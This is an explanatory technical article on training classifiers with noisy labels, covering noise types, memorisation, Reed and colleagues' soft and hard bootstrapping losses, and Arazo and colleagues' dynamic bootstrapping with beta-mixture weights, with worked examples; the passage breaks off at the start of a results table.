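# Soft and hard bootstrapping losses and self-correcting methods for noisy labels

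## Training a classifier when some labels are wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as deer, horse or dog. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or software, and some of those labels are wrong. Crowd workers misclick or do not know the answer, and labels scraped from the web repeat mistakes in the text beside the picture. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 training methods, reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The highest share is in Clothing1M, a dataset of a million pictures from online shops. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) explains that its labels came from keywords in the surrounding text.

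Researchers call these errors label noise. An example's given label is the one that comes with it, whether right or wrong. Checking every given label by hand would remove the problem, but usually costs too much for a large dataset. A cheaper approach is to let the classifier help correct its own training data, because partway through training it often predicts the true class of an example whose given label is wrong. However, training a classifier on its own predictions may also reinforce its mistakes, a problem called confirmation bias.

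### Softmax, one-hot labels and cross-entropy

A neural network classifier produces a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose that for a picture of a deer the network's scores are 2 for deer, 1 for horse and 0 for dog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

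A one-hot label is a list with a 1 in the place of the labelled class and 0 everywhere else, so that deer is (1, 0, 0) and horse is (0, 1, 0). Cross-entropy measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the training target t, the distribution towards which the loss pushes the model:

loss = −Σ t_c log p_c, summed over the classes c

With a one-hot target, the loss reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. This is −log 0.665 = 0.41 if the annotator wrote "deer" and −log 0.245 = 1.41 if the annotator wrote "horse". The formula also works for any other target whose entries are non-negative and add up to one, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the self-correcting losses use this property.

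Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, point out that the given label y enters the gradient only through the difference p − y. For the deer labelled as a deer, this difference is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Each step goes against the gradient, so the deer score rises and the other two fall. For the same picture labelled as a horse, the difference is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), which pushes the deer score down and the horse score up, both more strongly than the correct label pushes them in the opposite direction.

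### Symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise

Symmetric noise replaces the true class with a random one. With noise rate τ and c classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each of the wrong classes with probability τ/(c − 1). At τ = 0.4 with ten classes, an image of a deer keeps its label 60% of the time and is labeled a horse, a ship or a frog about 4.4% of the time each. Real annotators rarely make errors in this pattern, but researchers use it because they can generate it from a clean dataset in a few lines of code. Cordeiro and Carneiro describe it as the field's main baseline in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). They also warn that the same noise percentage can mean two different things. Some experimenters exclude the true class from the random draw, while others include it, which leaves a few "corrupted" labels correct. Under the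 second convention, 80% noise on ten classes means that 72% of the labels are wrong.

In asymmetric noise, the errors run between particular classes, usually similar ones. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard recipe in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and relabelled a fixed share of deer as horses, trucks as automobiles and birds as airplanes, and swapped cats and dogs. A transition matrix T can describe any such scheme, as well as symmetric noise. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j.

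Instance-dependent noise also varies with the individual picture. A stag in an open field nearly always gets the right label, while a distant doe with her head down may often be mislabelled as a horse. No single matrix can describe this noise, because two deer can have different chances of a wrong label. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) lists several ways to simulate it, including one that makes errors more likely near the boundary between two classes. It also introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, for which paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk relabelled the CIFAR training images. These datasets contain human errors that can be checked against the original labels.

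The type of noise can matter more than its amount. Under 80% symmetric noise, where 80% of labels are replaced by a random draw from all ten classes, including the true one, pictures of deer carry the label "deer" 28% of the time and every other label 8% of the time. The correct label is still by far the most common. If instead 60% of deer are labelled "horse", the labels contain a consistent false rule that cannot be identified as false from the labels alone. Patrini and colleagues' experiments with ordinary cross-entropy fit this reasoning. Their 14-layer network reached 87.8% on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, 85.0% when 20% of the labels in the affected classes were flipped, and 57.6% when 60% were flipped. The flips affect only five of the ten classes, so at the 60% rate about 30% of all labels were wrong, and a network that perfectly learned the majority label of every class would have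 scored 50%.

### Fitting the correct labels first and the wrong ones later

A neural network can fit random label errors instead of averaging them out the way a straight line fitted through scattered points does. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level for ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels, also without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), scored 85.75% on the test images. Random labels required no change to the training settings and lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images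 in 1,000 classes, the network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without regularisation and about 90% with it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, adds that this does not show that deep networks are incapable of generalising. They do generalise when the labels are good. But a practitioner with noisy labels can't take reassurance from a training loss near zero, since the network will reach it by fitting the wrong labels as well. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

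Self-correction is possible because a network fits most of the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones. The first stage is called early learning and the second memorisation. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, and then fell. They also tracked how many images lay so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change to the pixels would alter the predicted class. That number rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise, which suggests that fitting the wrong labels required a more complicated solution.

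The difference p − y explains much of this. At the start of training the predictions are uninformative, so every example affects the parameters with roughly equal strength. The correctly labelled deer move the parameters in a common direction, whereas the wrong labels move them in many directions and may cancel out, as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes. Later, the correct examples have little effect and the wrong labels account for most of what remains. Once the network gives deer pictures a probability of 0.98 for deer, a correctly labelled deer contributes a difference of only 0.02 in the deer entry, while a deer labelled as a horse contributes 0.98, or 49 times as much.

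Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points in a high-dimensional space. The proof assumes that the wrong labels are random and that correct ones stay in the majority, so it does not cover a consistent deer-to-horse rule. They also showed the sequence in a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. For many mislabelled images, the network first predicted the true class, then switched to the false label.

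### Best and last accuracy

Papers on noisy labels often report two figures for each run. Best accuracy is the highest test accuracy after any epoch, or pass through the training data, and last accuracy is the test accuracy when training ends. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, give both for an 18-layer ResNet trained with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. They drew the random labels from all ten classes, and the second column is calculated from that.

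| Labels replaced at random | Labels actually wrong | Best accuracy | Last accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 18% | 89.7% | 81.8% | 7.9 |
| 50% | 45% | 84.8% | 55.9% | 28.9 |
| 80% | 72% | 67.8% | 25.3% | 42.5 |

The gap is the accuracy lost to memorisation. In the bottom row, just over a quarter of the training labels were right, yet the network classified two thirds of the test images correctly at its peak. It lost most of that accuracy as training continued.

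The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Finding the peak requires some held-out labels, which may also be noisy. Symmetric errors in these labels lower the measured accuracy but leave the ranking of epochs roughly intact, while asymmetric errors can favour an epoch at which the network has learned the mislabelling pattern. Even stopping exactly at the peak gives only the accuracy in the best-accuracy column, which at 80% noise is 26 points below what the network achieves with clean labels. Stopping early also prevents the network from learning more from the harder, correctly labelled examples.

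The self-correcting methods therefore try to keep training while preserving what the network had learned at its peak. They use two signals from early learning. First, the network's prediction for a mislabelled example is often the true class, so it can replace the label. Second, the loss is higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, so it can help to find the errors. In the example above, the loss was 1.41 for "horse" and 0.41 for "deer". Memorisation destroys both signals, because a network that has fitted the wrong label predicts that label with a low loss. Any method that relies on these signals has to act before memorisation or slow it down.

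### What one can change without a clean set

Someone who has noisy labels and no verified ones can change the training target, change the labels themselves, or change which examples count.

Changing the target keeps the given label and blends it with the network's current prediction whenever the loss is computed. Rewriting the labels replaces the given label with the prediction, so the original may drop out of training. Both approaches keep every example in use, but they also risk training the network on its own errors. Song and colleagues note that false corrections accumulate, especially when there are many classes or many wrong labels.

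Selecting examples avoids false corrections because it gives suspect examples less weight or none. The usual rule, small-loss selection, treats the examples with the lowest current loss as correctly labelled. Cordeiro and Carneiro observe that a difficult picture with a correct label also has a high loss, so the rule tends to discard the examples the network could learn most from. Liu and colleagues add that the examples it keeps are easy ones with small gradients, which slows learning. Under asymmetric noise, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap heavily, and the rule is much less effective.

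Another approach, from Patrini and colleagues, estimates the transition matrix T and builds it into the loss instead of using the network's predictions as targets. For instance, the loss can multiply the predicted probabilities by T before comparing them with the given labels. This raised the 57.6% reported above to 84.5% with the exact matrix and to 74.8% with an estimated one. The exact matrix provides information missing from the labels, in this case that many of the examples labeled "horse" are deer, but it is not available in practice.

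Blending the given label with the network's own current prediction is known as bootstrapping. The word has two other established uses. In statistics, the bootstrap is a resampling method that estimates how much a result would vary by drawing many samples with replacement from the same data. Patrini and colleagues, who test bootstrapping losses, also mention 50,000 clean images "bootstrapped to 500k", apparently in this resampling sense. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, bootstrapping can mean a chain of ever larger models in which each one helps to train or supervise the next. A bootstrapping loss uses only one network and does no resampling.

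## The soft and hard bootstrapping losses

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) proposed two bootstrapping losses in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. Soft bootstrapping blends all the predicted probabilities into the training target, while hard bootstrapping blends in only the most likely class. The prediction weight, w, is the share of the target that comes from the prediction. Reed and colleagues used the same w for every example and kept it fixed during training.

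### Perceptual consistency

Reed and colleagues justify trusting the network's predictions with a notion they call perceptual consistency. A network is consistent if it makes the same prediction for inputs that are similar in its own learned features. Suppose an annotator labelled a picture of a deer "horse". The picture's features resemble those of many pictures labelled "deer", and the network has to fit all of them with the same parameters, so it will tend to predict "deer" here too. That disagreement is evidence against the label. If training then gives the label less influence, the network learns a more coherent representation of deer, and its predictions become a better check on other labels. Reed and colleagues also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

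Both losses use only the network's prediction for the picture in question, so similar pictures affect its target only through the shared parameters. Once the network has memorised "horse" for this deer, the blend reinforces the error. *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (2022) presents a method that compares examples explicitly, taking its targets from neighbours in feature space instead of from the classifier's output. The paper's reason is that even a linear classifier can fit random labels if the features have enough dimensions.

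### Yarowsky's word senses

The name "bootstrapping" goes back to 1995. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, by Yarowsky, described a program that works out which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. One of the test words was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in untagged text. As seed examples, Yarowsky labelled 82 occurrences near "life" as living plants and 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on these seeds learned further cues, such as "animal" and "equipment", and labelled the sentences on which its confidence passed a threshold. It then trained again on the larger set, repeating this until the labels stopped changing.

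The full version of the program averaged 96.5% accuracy across twelve words, compared with 96.1% for the same type of classifier trained on hand-tagged examples. The comparison slightly favours the program because only the program used the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document.

The loop could undo mistakes, because a sentence lost its label if the classifier's confidence later fell below the threshold. However, Yarowsky found that some strong cues "may become entrenched" as indicators of the wrong sense, a problem now called confirmation bias. He discouraged it by widening the window of surrounding words and randomly varying the threshold.

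Yarowsky's program starts with a few seeds and a large amount of unlabelled text. Abney's formal version, in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm* (2004), makes the seed labels "indelible", so only the labels the program assigned can change. With noisy labels, every example has a label and nobody knows which labels should be protected. Reed and colleagues therefore weigh the model's prediction against every given label. They also moved the correction into the loss, so it happens at every training step rather than in a separate loop around training.

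### The two losses

Let y be the one-hot given label, p the predicted probabilities, and z a one-hot list with its 1 in the place of the most likely class. The losses to minimise are:

soft loss = −Σ [(1 − w) y_c + w p_c] log p_c

hard loss = −Σ [(1 − w) y_c + w z_c] log p_c

Reed and colleagues write both formulas without the minus sign, which makes them quantities to maximise. They also use β for the weight on the given label, so β = 1 − w. In their experiments on handwritten digits, β = 0.95 (w = 0.05) worked best for soft bootstrapping and β = 0.8 (w = 0.2) for hard bootstrapping. Arazo and colleagues call these fixed-weight versions static bootstrapping.

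Take the deer labelled "horse", and suppose the network gives it probabilities of 0.2 for horse, 0.7 for deer and 0.1 for dog. In that order, the given label is (1, 0, 0), and ordinary cross-entropy is −log 0.2 = 1.609. Hard bootstrapping at w = 0.2 has the target (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the loss is

0.8 × 1.609 + 0.2 × 0.357 = 1.359,

where 0.357 is −log 0.7. Soft bootstrapping at w = 0.05 has the target (0.96, 0.035, 0.005) and a loss of 1.569. Both losses penalise the network less than cross-entropy does for disagreeing with the label, but at these weights neither comes close to excusing it.

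*Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* points out that cross-entropy is linear in the target, so mixing the labels gives the same value as taking a weighted sum of the two cross-entropies. Label smoothing, an older technique, also mixes the label with a second distribution, but a uniform one. It lowers the network's confidence in every class equally, whereas bootstrapping favours the class to which the network already assigns the highest probability.

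Soft and hard bootstrapping correspond to two values of a number T, which Reed and colleagues call a temperature. They multiply the network's scores by T before applying the softmax function that produces the blended-in prediction. Most authors divide by the temperature instead, which reverses its effect. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives soft bootstrapping. At T = 2, the prediction in the example sharpens from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.074, 0.907, 0.019), and at T = 5 the probability of deer is 0.998. An infinite T gives the one-hot list z used in hard bootstrapping. Reed and colleagues tested only T = 1 and infinity.

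They also compare the training to expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating missing values in the data from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. In bootstrapping, the missing values are the true labels. For each small batch of examples, the program computes the blended targets from the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts those targets better.

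Abney's analysis of Yarowsky's algorithm explains why such a loop can make steady progress. He proved that a slightly modified version lowers one cross-entropy objective until it reaches a point where the gradient vanishes. The labelling half of the loop contributes because, for a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is lowest when the label is the classifier's most likely class. The same reasoning covers hard bootstrapping, which amounts to minimising

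−(1 − w) log p_given − w log p_max,

where p_given is the probability on the given label and p_max is the highest probability in the list. Updating z never raises this quantity, and a small enough gradient step lowers it. The argument does not carry over to soft bootstrapping, since for a fixed classifier the predicted probabilities are not the target with the lowest cross-entropy.

### The soft loss and entropy minimisation

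Multiplying out the soft loss separates it into two familiar parts:

soft loss = (1 − w) × cross-entropy + w × entropy of the prediction

The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p_c log p_c, is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one class has all the probability. In the example the entropy is 0.802, so the loss is 0.95 × 1.609 + 0.05 × 0.802 = 1.569, as above. *Two-phase Pseudo Label Densification for Self-training based Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the loss in these terms. Soft bootstrapping is therefore ordinary training with a mild reward for confident predictions, whichever class they favor.

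The idea of rewarding confidence came from learning with few labels. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio observed that a classifier which models only the class given the input learns nothing from unlabelled examples by maximum likelihood, because any prediction is equally compatible with a missing label. Learning from them requires an assumption, and Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little. A classifier should then be sure of its answer almost everywhere, so they added the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled examples to the loss, with a weight λ. This tends to move the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. Conventional self-training, in which the classifier fills in the missing labels itself, corresponds to λ = 1.

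Grandvalet and Bengio tested this on two artificial clusters of points in 50 dimensions. A linear classifier's average error over 75 settings was 14.9% without the unlabelled points, 14.1% with the entropy term and 10.4% with all the true labels. Most of the gain came where the clusters were well separated. When they drew the class boundary through the middle of each cluster, cross-validation gave a λ close to zero and the unlabelled points made almost no difference.

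Reed and colleagues cite this work as equivalent to their soft loss, but Grandvalet and Bengio's criterion applies the entropy term only to unlabelled examples, where no label counteracts it, while soft bootstrapping applies it to labelled ones. There it competes with a cross-entropy term that has 19 times its weight when w = 0.05. The assumption about overlap matters here too, because the entropy term pushes the network to settle on one class even when a distant animal really could be a deer or a horse.

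### Holding the target constant

Whether soft bootstrapping is useful depends on how its gradient is computed. The prediction p appears twice in the loss, once inside the logarithm and once in the target, and the programmer can treat the target as a constant or as a function of the parameters.

With a constant target, the gradient with respect to the scores is the prediction minus the target, as for any cross-entropy. Substituting the soft target gives

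p − (1 − w) y − w p = (1 − w)(p − y).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 1 − w, so the self-correction disappears. At w = 0.05, training is the same except that each step is 5% shorter. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning*, confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. Using current predictions as fixed targets had little effect at any weight they tried, and they attribute this to its only reducing the learning rate. Their own method uses the prediction from the previous epoch, which differs from the current one and so leaves a correction in the gradient.

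If the gradient passes through the target as well, the entropy term contributes a pull of its own. Wu and colleagues derive its gradient for the score of class c as

p_c (−log p_c − H),

where H is the entropy of the prediction. A training step therefore raises the scores of classes whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and lowers the others. In the example that threshold is 0.448, and only deer, at 0.7, lies above it.

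Hard bootstrapping avoids the issue because a tiny change in the parameters does not alter which class is most likely. So z is constant anyway, and its part of the gradient is p − z. The table shows the full gradients for the mislabelled deer. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.

| Loss | Horse (given label) | Deer (prediction) | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
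| Cross-entropy | −0.800 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Soft, w = 0.05, constant target | −0.760 | 0.665 | 0.095 |
| Soft, w = 0.05, gradient through the target | −0.752 | 0.649 | 0.103 |
| Hard, w = 0.2 | −0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

In every row the deer score falls and the horse score rises. At these weights, bootstrapping weakens the push towards the wrong label but does not reverse it.

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from w. At equal weight, the two self-prediction terms would pull the deer score up about equally here, with gradients of −0.312 for the soft version and −0.300 for the hard one. They differ more when the network is undecided. With two classes and a prediction of 60% to 40%, the hard term pulls with a strength of 0.4 and the soft term with only 0.10. At an exact tie, the soft term has no pull, while the hard term pulls hardest, toward an arbitrarily chosen class.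 At 90% to 10%, the soft term is stronger, at 0.20 compared with 0.1 for the hard term. Hard bootstrapping is therefore riskier on a network that has not yet learned much.

Reed and colleagues' account fits both treatments of the soft target. Their description of an estimation step followed by a fitting step suggests a constant target, but the equivalence with entropy minimisation holds only if the gradient passes through the target. The same ambiguity arises in *Bootstrapped binary cross entropy Loss in pytorch*, a forum question in which a user posts an implementation of the soft loss and doubts that it is right. The code blends the label and the prediction, then makes the result a constant, which removes the entropy term.

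### Permuted digits and facial expressions

Reed and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for their experiments with deliberately wrong labels. They drew one random permutation of the ten labels and applied it to each training example's label with a chosen probability. If the permutation sends 3 to 8, every corrupted 3 is labeled 8. This is asymmetric noise, although the paired digits need not look alike. The classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 500 and 300 units.

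They first trained the network with ordinary cross-entropy, then continued with the bootstrapping loss. Starting from random parameters also worked, but the pretrained network reached a good result sooner. They compare the pretraining to Yarowsky's seeds. The gradients above suggest why it helps, since hard bootstrapping reinforces whichever class the network happens to predict.

The experiments included a third method, which also relies on consistency but does not blend targets. It treats the network's output as the true class and adds a layer that learns how often annotators assign each label to each class, much like the transition matrix T of Patrini and colleagues. This layer would not work reliably on its own, because nothing forces the network's output to represent the true class. The method therefore also reconstructs the input from the predicted class probabilities and adds the squared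 reconstruction error to the loss. If the network predicts 8 for an image of a 3 because the image is labeled 8, the reconstruction will be poor.

On the digits, reconstruction gave the highest accuracy, and its extra layer recovered the permutation from data with 40% noise. Hard bootstrapping was nearly as accurate without any model of the noise. It also needs no reconstruction, which is difficult for large photographs. Soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than ordinary training, with some benefit when the noise was heavy.

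The second experiment used the Toronto Face Database and added no artificial noise. The database has 112,234 face images, of which 4,178 are labeled with one of seven emotions. People often disagree about which emotion a face shows.

| Training method | Accuracy on facial emotions |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.3% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 85.6% |
| Hard bootstrapping | 86.8% |
| Reconstruction | 86.8% |

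The best earlier accuracy that Reed and colleagues list is 85.4%. Hard bootstrapping cut the error rate by about a tenth, from 14.7% to 13.2%. Soft bootstrapping's gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance, and the paper reports no measure of variation between runs. In the reconstruction method, the layer that models the annotators spread some probability to emotions that people commonly confuse, such as fear and surprise.

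### Missing labels in object detection

The largest improvement came on a different problem, finding people in photographs. Annotators draw boxes around people but miss some, and training then treats the missed people as background. Reed and colleagues used MultiBox, a network introduced in *Scalable Object Detection using Deep Neural Networks* (2013). MultiBox proposes a set of boxes and gives each a confidence score, between 0 and 1, for whether it contains an object.

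The loss is a separate two-class cross-entropy for each box location. Suppose the network is 90% confident about a person whom the annotator overlooked. The target is 0, so the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.303, a heavy penalty for a correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out a worse problem when the training data contains two people and only one has a box. To reduce the loss, the network has to learn some difference between them, when it should be learning what people have in common. Hard bootstrapping rounds the confidence to 0 or 1 and blends it into the target with weight w. At w = 0.2, the target for the overlooked person becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.863.

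Only several thousand images in the ImageNet detection data had labelled people, so Reed and colleagues first trained the network to locate objects of any type and then continued training it on people. The table gives average precision, which summarises how accurate the detections are as the network outputs more of them. It also gives recall at 60% precision, the share of people found when 60% of the detections are correct.

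| Training method | Average precision | Recall at 60% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.9% | 14.3% |
| Ignoring the top 4 boxes | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 43.6% | 42.8% |
| Hard bootstrapping | 44.6% | 43.9% |

Hard bootstrapping gained 13.7 points of average precision and tripled the recall. The soft version did almost as well, gaining 12.7 points, so Reed and colleagues probably did not hold its target constant here. A constant target would only have scaled down the ordinary gradient, and a slightly lower learning rate would be unlikely to add that much.

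An existing heuristic, shown in the second row, gave nearly the same improvement. It comes from *Scalable, High-Quality Object Detection* (2014) and leaves the most confident boxes in each image out of the loss, because they may contain people whom the annotators missed. It finished within half a point of hard bootstrapping and was slightly better when the aim was to find as many people as possible. Reed and colleagues regard it as a form of bootstrapping in which the top boxes take their own predictions as targets. *Scalable, High-Quality Object Detection* calls it hard bootstrapping, but its gradient is that of the soft loss with w = 1 and a constant target, so the two copies of the prediction cancel and these boxes contribute nothing to the gradient. For missing labels, most of the benefit seems to come from not penalizing confident detections, with little added by encouraging them.

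Results were much more modest on the full ImageNet detection task, which has 200 types of object. A MultiBox network proposes regions and a second network classifies each region, so Reed and colleagues could apply hard bootstrapping to either network.

| Region proposals | Classifier | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 39.8% |
| Cross-entropy | Hard bootstrapping | 40.0% |
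| Hard bootstrapping | Cross-entropy | 40.3% |
| Hard bootstrapping | Hard bootstrapping | 40.3% |

The total gain is half a point, and bootstrapping the region proposals alone, where the problem is missing boxes, is enough to get all of it. In the classifier, where the problem is wrong class labels, bootstrapping added at most 0.2 points. These detection experiments are therefore good evidence that the method can cope with missing labels, but little evidence that it can cope with wrong ones. The paper's support for the latter comes from the digit experiments and, more weakly, the face experiments.

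### The limits of a fixed weight

The following calculation, which is not in Reed and colleagues' paper, shows how much hard bootstrapping can help against a wrong label. It assumes an idealised form of memorisation, in which training takes small steps and the network can set the probabilities for one picture freely without affecting any other. If the network currently predicts "deer" for a picture wrongly labelled "horse", the target puts w on deer and 1 − w on horse. Training moves the prediction towards that target as long as deer remains the most likely class.

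If w is below 1/2, the target gives "horse" the larger share, so the probability of "horse" must eventually overtake that of "deer". The network's most likely class is then "horse" as well, the whole target moves to "horse", and training continues as with ordinary cross-entropy. Bootstrapping therefore only delays the network's learning of the wrong label. With two classes and a network that starts 98% sure of "deer", "horse" takes about 1.4 times as many steps to overtake "deer" at w = 0.2 as with ordinary cross-entropy, and about 2.3 times as many at w = 0.4.

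If w is above 1/2, deer has the larger share of the target and remains the top prediction. The predicted probabilities settle at w for deer and 1 − w for horse, for example 0.6 and 0.4, and stay there however long training lasts. The network's prediction can therefore continue to contradict the label, but the calculation is the same whichever of the two is right, so a correctly labelled horse that the network mistakes for a deer would remain misclassified.

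The soft loss is less able than the hard loss to preserve a prediction that disagrees with the label. In the same two-class setting, with the gradient passing through the target, such a prediction can persist only if w exceeds about 0.78 and the network is confident enough at the start. If the target is treated as a constant, the prediction cannot persist at any w below 1.

Networks fit similar pictures partly together, especially early in training, and a small w then has a more lasting effect. As an idealisation, suppose instead that a group of pictures is so similar that the network gives them all the same prediction. A share r of them are labelled "deer" and the rest "horse". If the network predicts "deer", the average target for deer is (1 − w) r + w, and the prediction persists as long as this is above 1/2. At w = 0.2 that requires only r > 0.375, so "deer" can persist even when up to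 62% of the labels are "horse", and vice versa. When r is between 0.375 and 0.625, the outcome depends on what the network predicted when bootstrapping began, so pretraining affects the outcome as well as the speed. If most of the deer in the group are labelled "horse", a network pretrained on those labels will probably start by predicting "horse", and bootstrapping will then help to preserve that prediction.

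A real network moves from something like the group case towards the isolated case as memorisation sets in. A fixed w of 0.2 can therefore strengthen what the network learned early but cannot stop it from fitting individual wrong labels later. Raising w also protects the network's early mistakes. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on the given label from 1.0 down to 0.1, again on CIFAR-10, with 40% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise. Both soft and hard bootstrapping performed well only at particular weights and became fragile when the given label had little weight. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between resisting the wrong labels and learning the basic patterns at the start of training.

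Reed and colleagues suggested changing the weight during training, since predictions are more reliable later on. Such a schedule could reduce the early mistakes, but at any given moment it would still apply the same w to a mislabelled deer, which needs a value above 1/2, and to a correctly labelled picture that the network gets wrong, which needs one near zero. *L2B* (2022), which introduces a later method that learns its weights using a small validation set, similarly objects that the original loss's single β for all examples does not stop the network from fitting the noisy ones and can lead to poor corrections.

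## Setting the weight for each example from its loss

Fixed-weight bootstrapping made almost no difference when Arazo and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10. With 80% of the labels replaced at random, hard bootstrapping with w = 0.2 finished at 25.7% accuracy and soft bootstrapping with w = 0.05 at 24.8%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary cross-entropy.

With a small fixed weight, the network still fits wrong labels, only later, while a large one also makes it harder for the network to correct its mistakes on correctly labelled examples. Arazo and colleagues therefore kept the two losses but gave each example its own weight w, equal to the estimated probability that its label is wrong, and called the method dynamic bootstrapping. They estimate this probability from the training losses alone, so the method needs no verified labels.

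### Fitting two distributions to the losses

Training starts with a warm-up on ordinary cross-entropy, which lasts 30 of the 120 epochs in the basic version. By then the network has fitted many of the correct labels and few of the wrong ones, so a histogram of the losses shows two overlapping humps. From then on, the program repeats four steps after every epoch:

1. It passes every training image through the network and records the cross-entropy between the prediction and the given label. This is always the ordinary cross-entropy, even though the network now trains on the bootstrapping loss.
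2. It divides the losses by the largest one, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and keeps them at least 0.0001 away from either end, where the fitting becomes numerically unstable.
3. It fits a mixture of two beta distributions to these values, one for the correct labels and one for the wrong labels.
4. For each example, it calculates the probability that the loss came from the second distribution, and uses this as w.

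A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. Its density at a loss ℓ is

p(ℓ) = Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a) Γ(b)) × ℓ^(a−1) × (1 − ℓ)^(b−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which for a whole number n equals (n − 1)!. The curve can be symmetrical or lean towards either end. That suits the correct labels, whose losses crowd together near zero, better than a bell curve does. When Arazo and colleagues substituted a Gaussian mixture in the full version of their method, final accuracy at 80% noise fell from 86.6% to 83.5%.

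Nobody knows which losses belong to which distribution, so the program uses expectation-maximisation. Given the current shape parameters and the share λ of examples in each distribution, it computes for every loss the probability γ that the loss came from distribution k:

γ_k = λ_k p_k(ℓ) / (λ_1 p_1(ℓ) + λ_2 p_2(ℓ))

It then takes the mean m and the variance s² of all the losses, weighting each loss by its γ_k, and sets the new parameters to

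a = m (m(1 − m)/s² − 1) and b = a(1 − m)/m.

The new λ_k is the average of γ_k over all examples. Ten rounds are enough, and the exact number matters little. Final accuracy was 87.2% with 5 rounds and 86.3% with 20. Refitting the mixture every five epochs instead of every epoch also did no harm.

### A worked example

The parameters here are invented but plausible for a network partway through training. Suppose the distribution for correct labels has a = 1 and b = 9, with a mean loss of 0.1, and accounts for 60% of the examples. The distribution for wrong labels has a = 4 and b = 4, with a mean of 0.5, and accounts for the other 40%. The largest loss in the dataset is 4.0.

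Take the deer labelled "horse" again, with predicted probabilities of 0.2 for horse, 0.7 for deer and 0.1 for dog. Its cross-entropy is 1.609, which becomes 0.40 after the division. At that point the density for correct labels is 9 × 0.6⁸ = 0.151, and the density for wrong labels is 140 × 0.4³ × 0.6³ = 1.935. Therefore

w = (0.4 × 1.935) / (0.4 × 1.935 + 0.6 × 0.151) = 0.90.

The hard target is now 0.1 for horse and 0.9 for deer. The gradient, prediction minus target, is 0.1 for horse, −0.2 for deer and 0.1 for dog, so a training step raises the deer score and lowers the horse score, whereas a step with a fixed w of 0.2 did the opposite.

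If an annotator had labelled the same picture "deer", the loss would be 0.357, or 0.09 after the division, and w would be 0.01. With these parameters, w is above 1/2 when the network gives the label a probability below about 34%.

The calculation uses only the picture's loss. Suppose a picture of a distant doe is correctly labelled "deer", but the network gives deer a probability of only 0.2 and horse 0.7. The loss is again 1.609 and w is 0.90, so the network now trains towards the wrong answer.

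### Fixed and dynamic weights compared

Each cell gives the best and last accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The noise level is the share of labels replaced by a random draw from all ten classes.

| Loss | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.8 / 93.7 | 89.7 / 81.8 | 84.8 / 55.9 | 67.8 / 25.3 |
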